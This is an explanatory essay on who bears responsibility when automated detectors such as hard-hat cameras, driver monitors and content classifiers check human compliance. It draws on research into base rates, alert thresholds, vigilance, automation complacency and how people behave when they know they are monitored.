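# Who is responsible when AI systems check whether people follow rules

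## What an automated compliance monitor does, and what it means to be responsible

An automated compliance monitor is a system that checks whether people follow a rule. Its core is a detector, software that classifies an image, a signal or a text as showing a breach or not. The monitor also includes the detector's alerts and what people do with them. Employers, carmakers, online platforms and public agencies install monitors mainly because people cannot look everywhere. A foreman cannot watch everyone at once, and no large platform could pay staff to read every post.

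Cameras on building sites flag workers who aren't wearing hard hats. The Texas Department of Insurance's *The role of video analytics in construction safety* (2025) presents them as a way for supervisors to step in before an injury. A driver monitor tracks a driver's eyes, head or hands for signs of inattention. It usually warns the driver first, and in some commercial fleets a manager also gets a report. A content classifier scores posts, images or videos against a platform's rules, such as those on nudity or threats. Depending on the score, the platform removes the post, leaves it up or sends it to a human moderator.

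### One alert, from the rule to the sanction

Before a camera system can catch a scaffolder crossing a construction site without a required hard hat, somebody has to restate the rule in terms of what shows up in pictures. *Passive Construction Site Safety Monitoring via Persona-Scaffolded Adversarial Chain-of-Thought VLM Verification* (Sriram, Mokaria and Singh, 2026) describes a system that requires a hat, a vest and gloves, and provisionally flags a violation when any of these stays out of view for a set time. It can therefore provisionally flag a worker who is wearing gloves but whose hands are hidden behind a stack of boards.

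The camera sends its pictures to the detector. *Vision-enabled detection of safety helmet compliance in construction zones* (Do and Pham, 2026) describes a design that finds faces and helmets separately, then pairs them by position. It counts a face without a matching helmet as a person without a helmet. As described, the design raises no alert for a bare-headed worker whose back is to the camera. When people stand close together, software that pairs items with people can also match one worker's helmet to another worker. Sriram and colleagues try to prevent this by drawing a box around each worker in the picture and assigning each item to the worker whose box contains the item's centre.

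Detectors of this kind return a score, and the monitor raises an alert when the score is above a set threshold. Some can also return an uncertain result. The detector described in *DetectProtectiveEquipment*, a reference page from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, can sort people into those who wear the required gear, those who do not, and those for whom it cannot determine either. Somebody then has to decide how to treat the uncertain cases. If they are all treated as compliant, some breaches will be missed, but treating them as breaches would wrongly accuse people whose hats were hidden behind a pole.

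In Do and Pham's system, an alert module uses criteria such as the severity of the breach or the time since detection to choose a recipient, who may be a supervisor, a safety officer or an emergency team. Their diagram doesn't show what happens next, although the scaffolder will notice only that part, whether it is a shout across the yard, a written warning or nothing at all. Sriram and colleagues' system processes footage only after the shift ends, then produces a report on each worker with time-stamped frames and the relevant federal safety standard. The report can support training or discipline, but it comes too late to get a worker to put on a hard hat before something falls.

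The people and organisations along this chain have very different views of it.

| Party | What it can see | What it can change |
|---|---|---|
| Watched person (worker, driver, user) | Their own conduct; often neither the score nor the threshold | Whether to follow the rule |
| Reviewer (supervisor, moderator) | The alerts, usually with the image or text | Whether to act on an alert, and whether to look beyond the alerts |
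| Deployer (employer, carmaker, platform, agency) | The log, the staffing, the accidents | The rule, the threshold, the reviewer's workload, the sanction |
| Vendor | Training data and test results; results in use only if the deployer shares them | The detector, its range of settings, its documentation |
| Regulator | What the law lets it inspect or demand, often after the event | Legal duties and penalties |

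A miss is a breach that produced no alert, so a reviewer who works only from alerts never sees one. The deployer can find misses only by paying someone to check cases that the detector passed.

Vendor and deployer often share control of the threshold. According to AWS's *ProtectiveEquipmentSummarizationAttributes*, a customer who wants a summary of who is wearing what protective equipment must set the minimum confidence, which has no default. Any value below 50% works like 50%, because the detector returns no prediction less certain than that. So the vendor sets a floor and the deployer picks a value above it, perhaps without realising that this choice affects how many people without helmets the system misses.

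Under the European Union's AI Act, a provider develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 AI incidents, adopts these definitions. An employer that uses a camera system it bought is a deployer, and a platform that moderates with a classifier it built is both. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of hiring software, points out that the phrase "human in the loop" does not establish who is responsible. It recommends that deployers record, for every stage, who can change a score or filter, who approves an action and how the person concerned can contest the data.

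### Why most alerts can be wrong

Two rates describe a detector at a given threshold. The detection rate is the share of breaches that it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of compliant cases that it flags by mistake. Someone who has just received an alert needs another number, precision, which is the share of alerts that are right. Precision depends on both rates and also on the base rate, the share of checked cases that are real breaches:

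precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false-alarm rate)

Suppose a detector runs 10,000 checks, of which 1% are breaches. It catches 95% of breaches and wrongly flags 2% of compliant cases. It therefore flags 95 of the 100 breaches, misses 5, and flags 198 of the 9,900 compliant cases. The supervisor gets 293 alerts, and about 32% of them are right. If the crew improves until only 0.1% of checks are breaches, the supervisor gets about 209 alerts, and only about 5% of them are right.

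| In 10,000 checks | 1% are breaches | 0.1% are breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches | 100 | 10 |
| True alerts | 95 | 9.5 |
| Misses | 5 | 0.5 |
| False alarms | 198 | about 200 |
| Precision | about 32% | about 4.5% |

The detector is as accurate as before. False alarms come from compliant people, who are now slightly more numerous, while true alerts require breaches, which have almost disappeared. So when a monitor leads more people to wear their hats, a supervisor has less reason to believe any one of its alerts. *Why Better Operators Receive Worse Warnings* (Meyer and Bitan, 2002) showed the same effect for people who run an industrial process, first analytically and then in an experiment. Skilled operators prevent the events that should trigger warnings, so the warnings they do get are less informative.

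The same arithmetic applies in computer security. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small network that logs a million records a day, about twenty of which are traces of intruders. If a detector caught all twenty and falsely flagged 1 in 100,000 of the other records, two thirds of its alarms would be right. If it falsely flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be. Axelsson believed, but had not measured, that the security officer would learn to ignore alarms well before accuracy fell that low. Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997), in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, likewise concluded that car collisions are so rare that most alarms can be false even when the system is sensitive and its false-alarm rate is low.

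The problem tends not to show in published accuracy figures, because test sets are full of breaches. Do and Pham report an average precision above 97%, but about 60% of the pictures they gathered for training and testing show at least one bare head, far more than a working site would have. If six in ten checks involved a breach, the detector in the example above would have a precision of nearly 99%, compared with 32% on an ordinary site, even though its two rates stayed the same. Do and Pham also count a helmet as the positive result, so their "false positive" is a bare-headed worker who passes as helmeted, which a safety officer would call a miss.

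Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets more violations go undetected. In Do and Pham's tests, precision reached 100% at a threshold of 0.911, but the best balance between precision and detection rate came at 0.444. Sriram and colleagues set theirs at 0.15 because they consider a missed violation usually worse than a false alarm that a later check throws out. In their system, a second AI model does that check. They credit its most elaborate version with a 12% gain in precision, but they base this on their own informal review of twelve videos, which is thin support. Where there is no second model, the supervisor has to check the alerts, including the extra false alarms that a low threshold produces.

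A threshold can also decide which cases a person ever sees. According to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition FAQs*, platforms can send posts to human review when the classifier's confidence falls below a set level, or they can send a random sample. If a platform uses only the confidence rule, reviewers never see the classifier's confident mistakes. Other designers have tried to change the base rate. SAVE-IT, an older US research programme documented by the Volpe Center, set out to adjust collision warnings to the driver's distraction. Warnings that sound mainly when the driver is looking away come at times when a crash is likelier.

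When the monitor raises no alert, there is nearly always no breach. In the example with 1% breaches, 9,707 checks produce no alert, and 5 of those, about one in 2,000, miss a breach. The same monitor can therefore seem dependable to a manager who sees a log with few alerts and nearly useless to the supervisor who has to answer them.

### What "responsible" can mean

In United Nations University's *Who Is Responsible for Workplace Injuries* (2025), Mpedi and Marwala ask whether, when an AI system injures a worker, the employer is at fault for using it or the developer for building it badly. They find no clear answer in existing law. Part of the difficulty is that "responsible" has several senses. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished several of them, and Porter, Ryan and colleagues adapt his list to AI systems in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023).

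Causal responsibility is the broadest sense of responsibility. A person or thing has it if they are one of the causes of an outcome, even if they are not the main one. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of some set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. By that test, a detector's miss helps cause an injury only if an alert would have led somebody to act in time.

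Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a supervisor's duty to check for hats. Porter and colleagues add that a duty should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. A supervisor's duty to look into 293 alerts while directing a crane may well fail this standard.

On most accounts, moral responsibility, in the sense that makes blame or praise fair, has two conditions. The control condition is that the person could have acted otherwise, free of compulsion. The knowledge condition is that they knew what they were doing and could foresee what might follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with the example of John, who presses a wall button in a fitness centre, starts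 a treadmill and so causes Mary to fall and break her arm. If John thought the button was a light switch, he has an excuse, unless his ignorance is his own fault, for example because he threw away the instruction booklet unread.

Philosophers disagree about how far that exception reaches. Michael Zimmerman and others hold that John is culpable for discarding the booklet only if he was aware, as he did it, that he was doing wrong. If he wasn't, we have to ask the same question about an earlier choice, and often about one before that, so this view ends up excusing a great many people. Their opponents think John can be culpable if he believed it was wrong but didn't have that belief in mind at the time, or if he simply could have found out. Supervisors who mute a stream of alerts, two thirds of them false, are in John's position. They do not know about the bare head, and whether that excuses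 them depends on what they should have expected when they muted the stream.

People can receive many warnings and still not know that something is wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes the Therac-25, a radiation machine that massively overdosed six patients in the 1980s. One operator testified that she had grown used to its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. She tended to ignore them, so she failed to notice when the machine was set to overdose a patient. Designers, testers and managers had also made mistakes. This pattern is known as the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to an outcome that it is hard to say who should answer for it.

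Legal liability has its own rules. In common-law countries, a negligence claim requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the duty's scope. The law can also treat an employer as knowing of a hazard that reasonable diligence would have revealed, even if nobody knew of it. It can also make one party liable for another's wrong, usually an employer for an employee's. Porter and colleagues list causation as a condition of liability, but *What's my role?* (2024), which builds on their work, notes that a party can be vicariously responsible without any causal contribution.

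Finally, responsibility can mean the blame that people actually assign. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes being responsible from being held responsible, and observers can hold the wrong party responsible, or one that cannot bear responsibility. The mock jurors in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) assigned part of the fault to the AI system itself, which is not a legal person and cannot pay.

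### One missed hard hat

Back on the site, the scaffolder takes off his hard hat in the heat, and a falling bolt injures him. The camera films him and the detector scores his bare head at 0.40. But the safety manager, tired of complaints about false alarms, recently raised the threshold to 0.50 and told nobody, so no alert goes out. The supervisor used to walk the yard every hour but stopped when the cameras went up.

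The causes include the loose bolt, the bare head, the new threshold and the end of the hourly walks. The detector's miss is also a cause if the supervisor would have responded to an alert in time. The scaffolder had a duty to wear the hat, and the supervisor still had a duty to check, since nobody had rewritten the supervisor's job when the cameras were installed. The safety manager comes closest to meeting both conditions of moral responsibility for the failure to catch the breach, because the manager knew that a higher threshold would hide some bare heads and was free to leave it alone. The supervisor could have kept doing the walks but believed, perhaps reasonably, that an alert would come. A court may instead hold the company liable for what its staff did. The scaffolder's workmates may blame the supervisor, or "the AI".

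If the vendor had fixed the threshold at 0.50 and described the detector as catching every bare head, much of the moral responsibility would shift from the manager to the vendor, but the supervisor would still have the same duty to check.

Adding a human reviewer does not settle who is responsible either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses a reviewer who approves three hundred of an AI system's proposals a day, and argues that under European data-protection law the organisation remains accountable. Such a reviewer is at most what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a moral crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over. The book offers this as a proposition, because no court has yet divided responsibility between an AI agent's principal and its reviewer. When the scaffolder's employer put up cameras and the supervisor stopped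 walking the yard, which responsibilities moved, and which only seemed to?

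## How supervisors' attention changes when a detector does the looking

The supervisor on the scaffolder's site may have stopped checking for hard hats through small, reasonable steps, without ever deciding to stop. Before the cameras went up, the hourly walks to look for bare heads also took the supervisor past the ladders, the guardrails and the loose fittings on the top deck. In the first weeks with the cameras, the supervisor keeps walking and compares the alerts with what is there. Misses are rare, so the walks turn up little that is new. When a delivery is late or the crane driver needs directions, the walks get shorter, and eventually they stop. From then on, the supervisor waits for an alert and checks the picture attached to it.

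Nobody now looks for breaches that the detector misses, checks areas without cameras, or watches for hazards that have no detector. Nobody checks the monitoring equipment either. A camera with mud on its lens may send no alerts, so it can be mistaken for a working camera on a site where everyone is wearing a hard hat.

In principle, the supervisor could keep checking all of this. Since the 1940s, psychologists have measured how well people do this kind of checking, mostly with radar operators, radiologists and pilots in mind, and the results are not encouraging.

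### Watching for something that seldom happens

In 1943 the British air force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*. Mackworth built a test in which people watched a pointer move around a clock-like dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double steps. Sessions lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people could not stay attentive without making mistakes.

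Watchers missed more double steps after the first half hour. Klein and Feltmate (2025) recount in *The vigilance decrement* that a telephone call, a half-hour rest, or telling people how well they were doing could reduce or remove the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive had no effect. Later work puts much of the decline even earlier. *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection* gives 20 to 35 minutes as the typical span, with half of the decline in the first 15.

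Researchers still disagree about what declines as people keep watching for signals. Watchers may get worse at telling signals from non-signals, become more reluctant to report doubtful ones, or stop attending to the display. A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 experimental conditions. In the vast majority, people got worse at telling signals from non-signals, with an average drop of about 0.7 standard deviations. Thomson and colleagues objected that watchers in many modern tests make hardly any false reports. When these watchers become more cautious, only their correct reports can fall, and the usual formulas then wrongly show that they have become worse at telling signals from non-signals. To test this, Thomson and colleagues had people watch for words naming four-legged animals and included the names of other creatures as lures. On the targets and lures alone, people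 became more cautious but no worse at telling the two apart. Klein and Feltmate accept that such artefacts occur, but they think it goes too far to rule out a real loss in every setting. The answer matters to employers because a sharper screen helps only if watchers have trouble seeing the signals.

The clock test applies only partly to a building site. Mackworth's double steps were over in a moment, but the psychologist Donald Broadbent concluded in 1971 that detection does not decline when signals stay in view. A man who works at a bench all morning without a hard hat stays in view, so a supervisor will probably notice him at some point. Ducking under a suspended load for ten seconds is much more like a double step.

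### When breaches become rare

People also miss things more often when those things are rare, even with unlimited time to look. In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search displays for a target. People missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* gives these figures and lists later experiments with the same result for driving hazards, baggage X-rays and medical images.

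Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. They spread the cases over nine months, so that cancers made up about 1% of what the radiologists saw. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Later, six of them read the same 100 cases in one laboratory session, where half the cases were cancers, and missed 12%. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic were found by all six.

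The two settings differed in how common cancer was, and the readers in the laboratory also knew they were in a study. But as Evans and colleagues point out, we would expect people to try harder with patients who seemed real. The readers may also have been more willing to call a case cancer in the laboratory, where they wrongly flagged 27% of the healthy cases, compared with 20% in the clinic, though that difference could have been due to chance.

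People miss even rarer targets more often. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of targets that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

In the earlier example, only 5 of the 9,707 checks without an alert were breaches, or about 0.05%. A supervisor who audited all 9,707 pictures, and did as well as the players did with their rarest items, would find one or two of the five. Reviewing alerts is easier because about a third of them are real breaches.

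People miss rare targets partly because they stop searching sooner. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies in which people looked at fewer objects per image as threats became rarer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, emphasize boredom more. Their 60 participants each made 1,420 searches for a T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of the displays. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses when Ts were rare.

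Not every experiment finds the effect. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* reports no rise in misses for rare lesions, even among novices, perhaps because the task was fairly easy. A bare head is also easy to spot in a clear, close picture, but not when it is forty metres away behind netting. Where the effect occurs, it is hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list remedies that failed, including making people wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at.

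### Leaving it to the machine

The people in those experiments mostly searched without help. When a machine is searching too, people have a reason to look less. This is called automation complacency, which means checking less carefully because an automated system seems to be doing the checking.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simplified flight simulation with three tasks. Participants kept a target centred and managed fuel by hand, while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. The software always caught 14 of them (87.5%) for some participants and 9 (56.25%) for others, and for the rest it alternated between those two rates from block to block. All participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch the faults it missed.

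After four blocks, participants whose software alternated between good and poor were catching more than 80% of its misses. Those with consistent software caught far fewer, and whether it was consistently good or poor made no significant difference. The experimenters switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. Participants used to consistent software then improved, but they did not catch up with the others. So a monitor that misses nearly half of all faults may make people as complacent as one that misses an eighth, if its performance is consistent. But the experiment had only 24 participants across all conditions, so it could have failed to detect a modest difference between good and poor software.

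Complacency depended on the two manual tasks. When people in Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's (1993) study only had to watch the gauges, they detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the software was. A later review, Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also ties complacency to tasks that compete for attention, and reports that it affects experts as well as novices and that practice does not remove it. The review also covers automation bias, the tendency to let a machine's output replace one's own check. A reviewer with this bias may do nothing because no alert came, or may respond to a false alert by writing up a worker for a missing hat that is plainly visible in the picture.

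Supervisors can become complacent without daydreaming. Those who no longer watch the yard may be concentrating hard on the crane. *Out of the Loop, in Your Bubble* tested 16 people and found that their minds did not wander more when the automation they supervised was more reliable.

### False alarms and the threshold

Complacent supervisors trust the absence of alerts too much. After enough false alarms, supervisors also stop trusting the alerts they get, which is usually called alarm fatigue. In a review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common reason people neglect it. They trace many of these alarms to designers who ignored the base rate (how often the problem being detected occurs) when they set the balance between false alarms and misses.

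According to one account, probability matching, people's responses fall until they respond about as often as there is something to respond to. Klein and Feltmate cite an analysis of 30 published studies that strongly supports this account. Watchers at first reported more signals than there were. As their reports fell towards the true number, they missed more real signals. The watchers had to spot these signals themselves, so applying the result to alerts from a machine is an extrapolation.

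Suppose it does apply. In the earlier example, 32% of alerts are right, so a supervisor who matches that rate will act on about 32% of all alerts. If real and false alerts look the same at first glance, the supervisor will deal with only about 31 of the 95 breaches the detector caught. This is a pessimistic case, since a supervisor who opens the picture can usually do better than chance, but a tired supervisor may not open it.

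The deployer can change the detector's threshold. For example, the same detector might catch 99% of breaches and wrongly flag 6% of compliant cases at a lower threshold, but catch 80% and wrongly flag 0.5% at a higher one. The table gives the results for 10,000 checks with 100 breaches.

| Threshold | True alerts | False alarms | Precision | Breaches dealt with if the supervisor acts on every alert | Breaches dealt with if the supervisor matches |
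|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 99 | 594 | 14% | 99 | about 14 |
| Middle | 95 | 198 | 32% | 95 | about 31 |
| High | 80 | about 50 | 62% | 80 | about 49 |

Complacent and fatigued supervisors need opposite alert thresholds. Complacent supervisors act on every alert but look at nothing else, so they need a low threshold because nobody will catch what the detector misses. A high threshold is better for supervisors worn down by false alarms, who would otherwise ignore most of the real alerts. The same person can be both complacent and fatigued. On the scaffolder's site, raising the threshold was a sensible response to fatigue, but the supervisor had already stopped doing the walks that might have caught the extra misses. A better detector or more time for each alert would ease both problems.

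### Does the reviewer still add anything?

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, described much of this problem in industrial plants in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She observed that designers who automate a process because they consider its operators unreliable still leave those operators the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, along with the job of monitoring the automation. Nobody can watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour, so the plant needs an automatic alarm. Somebody then has to notice when the alarm stops working, but operators do not watch closely over a system that has run well for a long time. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy out readings without taking them in.

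Operators' skills fade from disuse, although a breakdown demands more skill than normal running. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day depended on former manual operators, whose successors would never have learned the work. And if a firm installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, Bainbridge says that judging those decisions is an impossible task for the operator.

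That last point matters little for hard hats. A supervisor can tell at a glance whether someone in a clear picture is wearing one, and the firm bought the cameras to cover many places at once, not to recognize hats better than a supervisor can. So a supervisor can readily check an alert. Noticing a missing alert is much harder, and Bainbridge's argument fully applies to that task. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously, but a camera with a muddy lens can miss violations without any obvious sign that something is wrong.

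Whether a detector and a reviewer together do better than the reviewer alone depends on three quantities. Let *d* be the share of breaches that the detector flags, *a* the share of those true alerts that the reviewer acts on, and *h* the share of the detector's misses that the reviewer finds unaided. Together they deal with this share of all breaches:

*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *h*

If the detector flags 95% of breaches and the reviewer acts on every alert, together they deal with at least 95% of breaches, even if the reviewer checks nothing else. Complacency then does little harm. If the detector flags only 56.25%, like the poorer software in the flight simulation, a supervisor who used to find 80% of breaches alone must find 54% of those the detector misses to match that rate. And if the detector flags 95% but the supervisor acts on only 32% of the true alerts and checks nothing else, together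 they deal with about 30% of breaches. A conscientious supervisor checking in person without a detector might well do better.

Experiments have found mixed effects. In another part of their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues automated one of the three tasks at a time. People did better at some of the tasks they still did by hand, though this benefit shrank with practice. They showed no lasting loss when they went back to doing everything themselves. But they noticed only 25% to 50% of the irregularities planted in the automated task. A supervisor with cameras may likewise direct the crane better while noticing less of what happens in the yard.

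*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites research suggesting that people may do worse with an automated aid than without one when its reliability is below about 70 to 75%. Bainbridge mentions a study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and also had to check the computer.

A cut-off of 70 to 75% should not be applied directly to building sites, because a foreman who sees each worker for a few minutes a day finds only a small share of breaches alone, and even a mediocre detector could increase the number found. The case for pairing a detector with a human reviewer is strongest where the detector catches nearly everything and the reviewer has time for each alert, and weakest where a mediocre detector has replaced regular walks by an experienced supervisor.

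### Hazards that no camera scores

All of this counts only breaches of the rule that the detector checks. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) objects that specialists in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, tend to treat variation in how people work as a liability to eliminate or control. It argues that few of the field's usual solutions would work without that variation. An example of useful variation is a supervisor who departs from procedure by leaving the alert queue for ten minutes to find out why a ladder is standing at an odd angle.

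A steady supply of alerts may make such detours rarer. Becker and colleagues had people search for two rare targets, a T and an O, and scattered extra trials among the real ones. Each extra trial contained a target, which the experimenters pointed out afterwards. People became better at finding whichever letter came up more often in the extra trials, with limited benefit for the other. Eye tracking showed that they directed their gaze to shapes resembling the letter they had been finding and did not inspect more of the display.

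Hard-hat alerts are somewhat like those extra trials, because each one directs the supervisor to a head and is soon confirmed or dismissed. They may well teach supervisors to look at heads, though we can't estimate the size of that effect on building sites from an experiment with letters. Managers have their own reason to concentrate on hats, because they can count bare heads, chart them by week and praise the crew when the number falls. They have no such chart for worn slings or for workers too tired to be on a scaffold. On the scaffolder's site, the monitor could at best have reported the bare head, and someone would have had to walk past the loose bolt to find it.

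## How people behave when a machine checks them

When cameras were installed on the scaffolder's site, the supervisor stopped checking for missing hard hats. The scaffolder's behavior may have changed too. Employers expect people to follow a rule more often on camera because they are more likely to be caught breaking it. But workers could also come to rely on the camera to enforce the rule, and feel that going without a hat is fine as long as nobody objects. In restaurants, hospitals and trucks, researchers have mostly found that people follow rules more often when monitored. The evidence that monitoring weakens workers' own sense of responsibility is thinner and comes mainly from experiments, but this effect may help explain why some monitoring systems improve compliance less than employers hoped.

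### Do watched people feel less responsible?

The main evidence that monitoring can backfire comes from *Stripped of agency* (Thiel, Bonner and colleagues, 2023), which the researchers summarised for managers in *Monitoring Employees Makes Them More Likely to Break Rules* (2022). They first surveyed more than 100 US employees, some of whom were monitored at work. The monitored employees were substantially more likely to take unapproved breaks, ignore instructions, damage property, steal office equipment and deliberately work slowly.

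The survey shows that monitoring and rule-breaking tend to occur together, but it cannot show that one causes the other. Rule-breaking may lead to monitoring, as when a warehouse installs cameras because it keeps losing stock. Bad managers could also cause both, if they install more software than other managers and their staff resent them enough to steal. Employers also can't use the survey to learn which types of monitoring do harm. In BRINK News' *Are You Happy to Be Electronically Monitored by Your Company?*, Thiel explains that the research covered monitoring in general.

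To test for causation, Thiel and colleagues gave another 200 US employees a series of tasks and told half of them that they were under electronic surveillance. Everyone then had an opportunity to cheat, and those told about the surveillance were more likely to do so. The researchers decided whom to tell, so an earlier theft or a bad employer can't explain the difference. The summary for managers does not give the size of the difference.

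Thiel and colleagues think that monitoring weakens people's sense of agency, the feeling that their choices are their own. In their view, monitored people then see their conduct as the responsibility of whoever is in charge, which psychologists call displacement of responsibility. This makes them feel freer to do things they would normally consider wrong. In support, the researchers report that monitored participants more often held the authority figure behind the surveillance responsible for their behaviour. This is weaker evidence than the cheating itself, because people who have just cheated have an obvious reason to say someone else was responsible. The shift in responsibility could be an excuse for the cheating rather than its cause.

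*To Trust or Not* (Laird, 2014) compared people watched by a webcam, people watched by researchers, and people trusted to work alone. In a university computer lab, 114 people had five minutes to search 20 grids of numbers for pairs that add up to 10, and could earn up to $5. Some worked with a webcam pointed at their keyboard and papers, not knowing it was switched off. Others worked while researchers walked around the room. The researchers told the rest that they were trusted to follow the instructions, then left. Within each group, half the participants had to mark their answers so that Laird could check them, and half only reported a score. If a group's unchecked scores were higher than its checked ones, some people in that group probably lied.

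| How participants worked | Average unchecked score | Average checked score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone and trusted | 8.4 | 9.1 | −0.8 |
| With researchers walking around | 12.0 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| With a webcam | 9.0 | 7.4 | 1.6 |

These averages allow for differences in gender, tiredness and skill at mental arithmetic. Only the gap under human observers was too large to be explained by chance. Laird suggests that people in front of a webcam may have feared a recording, taken the camera as a sign that the task mattered, or disliked the camera less than a person at their shoulder. But each average comes from 19 people, and the difference between the webcam gap and the human gap could easily be chance too. The experiment provides some evidence that people lie more when someone watches them than when someone trusts them, but very little evidence on whether a machine is better or worse than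 a human observer.

### Monitors that reduced rule-breaking

Thiel and colleagues accept that monitoring can deter people when it targets one kind of misconduct and leads to a quick response, as when shop staff know they will be fired if a camera catches them stealing. Restaurants fit that description well. KCCU (2013), an American radio station, reported that a modern till records every drink a bartender gives away and every bill a waiter cancels, and that employers can search those records for common scams.

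Pierce, Snow and McAfee (2015), in *Cleaning House*, studied 392 restaurants belonging to five firms that adopted theft-monitoring software at different times. Theft fell and productivity rose, mainly because staff changed their behaviour, not because the thieves left. Revenue rose by about 7%, according to WashU's *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*. The software can count only the scams it looks for, so a fall in its count might just mean that waiters had found other scams. The rise in revenue makes this less likely, because it is hard to see how other scams would bring in more money.

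Hospitals have a harder problem, since caregivers who skip hand-washing are usually busy rather than dishonest. In *Motivating Process Compliance Through Individual Electronic Monitoring* (2017), Staats, Dai and colleagues used data from 71 hospital units whose staff wore radio badges. The badges recorded when caregivers entered a patient's room and whether they used the soap or sanitizer dispenser. The units started at different times over three years. Staats, Dai and colleagues explain in a 2015 conference abstract of the same title that this let them separate the badges' effect from general trends or a public campaign.

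When hospitals used RFID badges to monitor hand-washing, compliance rose from about 40% to about 55% on average, according to RFID Journal's *Researchers Say RFID-Related Process Improvements Require Managerial Commitment* (2016). Workers without badges did not change their habits, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Hospital Hand-Washing*. *Obstacles to the successful introduction of an electronic hand hygiene monitoring system* (Levin, Razon and colleagues, 2019) describes an intensive care unit that tried a similar system with personal bracelets and removed it after it failed.

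The truck studies come closest to showing which part of a monitoring system changes how people drive. *Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2016) followed 315 delivery trucks and oilfield pickups for about two years. Each had a recorder with one camera facing the road and another facing the driver. In one period, drivers in the test groups saw only a small light that flashed yellow or red after a harsh manoeuvre. In another, they had the light and also met privately with a supervisor to watch videos of their own worst driving. A control group had the recorder but neither kind of feedback.

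Before the light or coaching was introduced, about 10.5% of the sampled videos from the test groups showed seriously risky driving, such as texting at the wheel. The figure fell to 7.5% with the light alone and 6.0% with coaching. In the control group, which had neither, it fell from 12.6% to 9.8%. The improvement with the light alone was not statistically better than the control group's, but coaching cut the odds of risky driving to roughly half of what the control group's trend would predict. Coaching had this effect even though about one in eight of the drivers who should have had a session never got one.

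Drivers in that study knew about the recorders from the start, so they may have been driving better than usual even during the first measurements. Researchers from Virginia Tech avoided this problem by having a vendor install devices in oilfield pickups without telling the drivers, according to Claims Journal's *Study Shows Monitoring Plus Coaching Can Cut Risky Driving in Half* (2020). After the drivers learned about the devices and received coaching, speeding fell by 60% and aggressive driving by 50%. Since the disclosure and the coaching went together, we can't tell how much each contributed.

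### When a penalty becomes a price

Some of the hospitals stopped using the badges, typically after about a year, when the money ran out, but kept counting how often staff used the dispensers. RFID Journal reports that compliance in those units was about 46% before the badges and settled at about 44% after the hospitals stopped using them. The two-point drop is small, and the hospitals that stopped may have differed from the others. More strikingly, a year of extra hand-washing does not seem to have become a habit.

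In WashU's *What studying hand-washing is teaching about compliance*, Hengchen Dai, one of the researchers, suggests that monitoring may have replaced caregivers' own reasons for washing their hands with fear of a penalty. Once the badges were gone, they would have had neither motive. Economists call this crowding out. Dai adds that the team has no data on the caregivers' psychology, and a simpler possibility is that staff took the end of the badges as a sign that managers no longer cared.

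*A Fine Is a Price* (2000), by the economists Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, describes the best-known example of crowding out, which did not involve machines. Day-care centres in Israel began to fine parents who collected their children late, and more parents then came late. The economists suggested that parents had felt bad about keeping a teacher waiting, and that the small fine turned the teacher's extra time into a service they could buy. Parents went on coming late after the centres dropped the fine.

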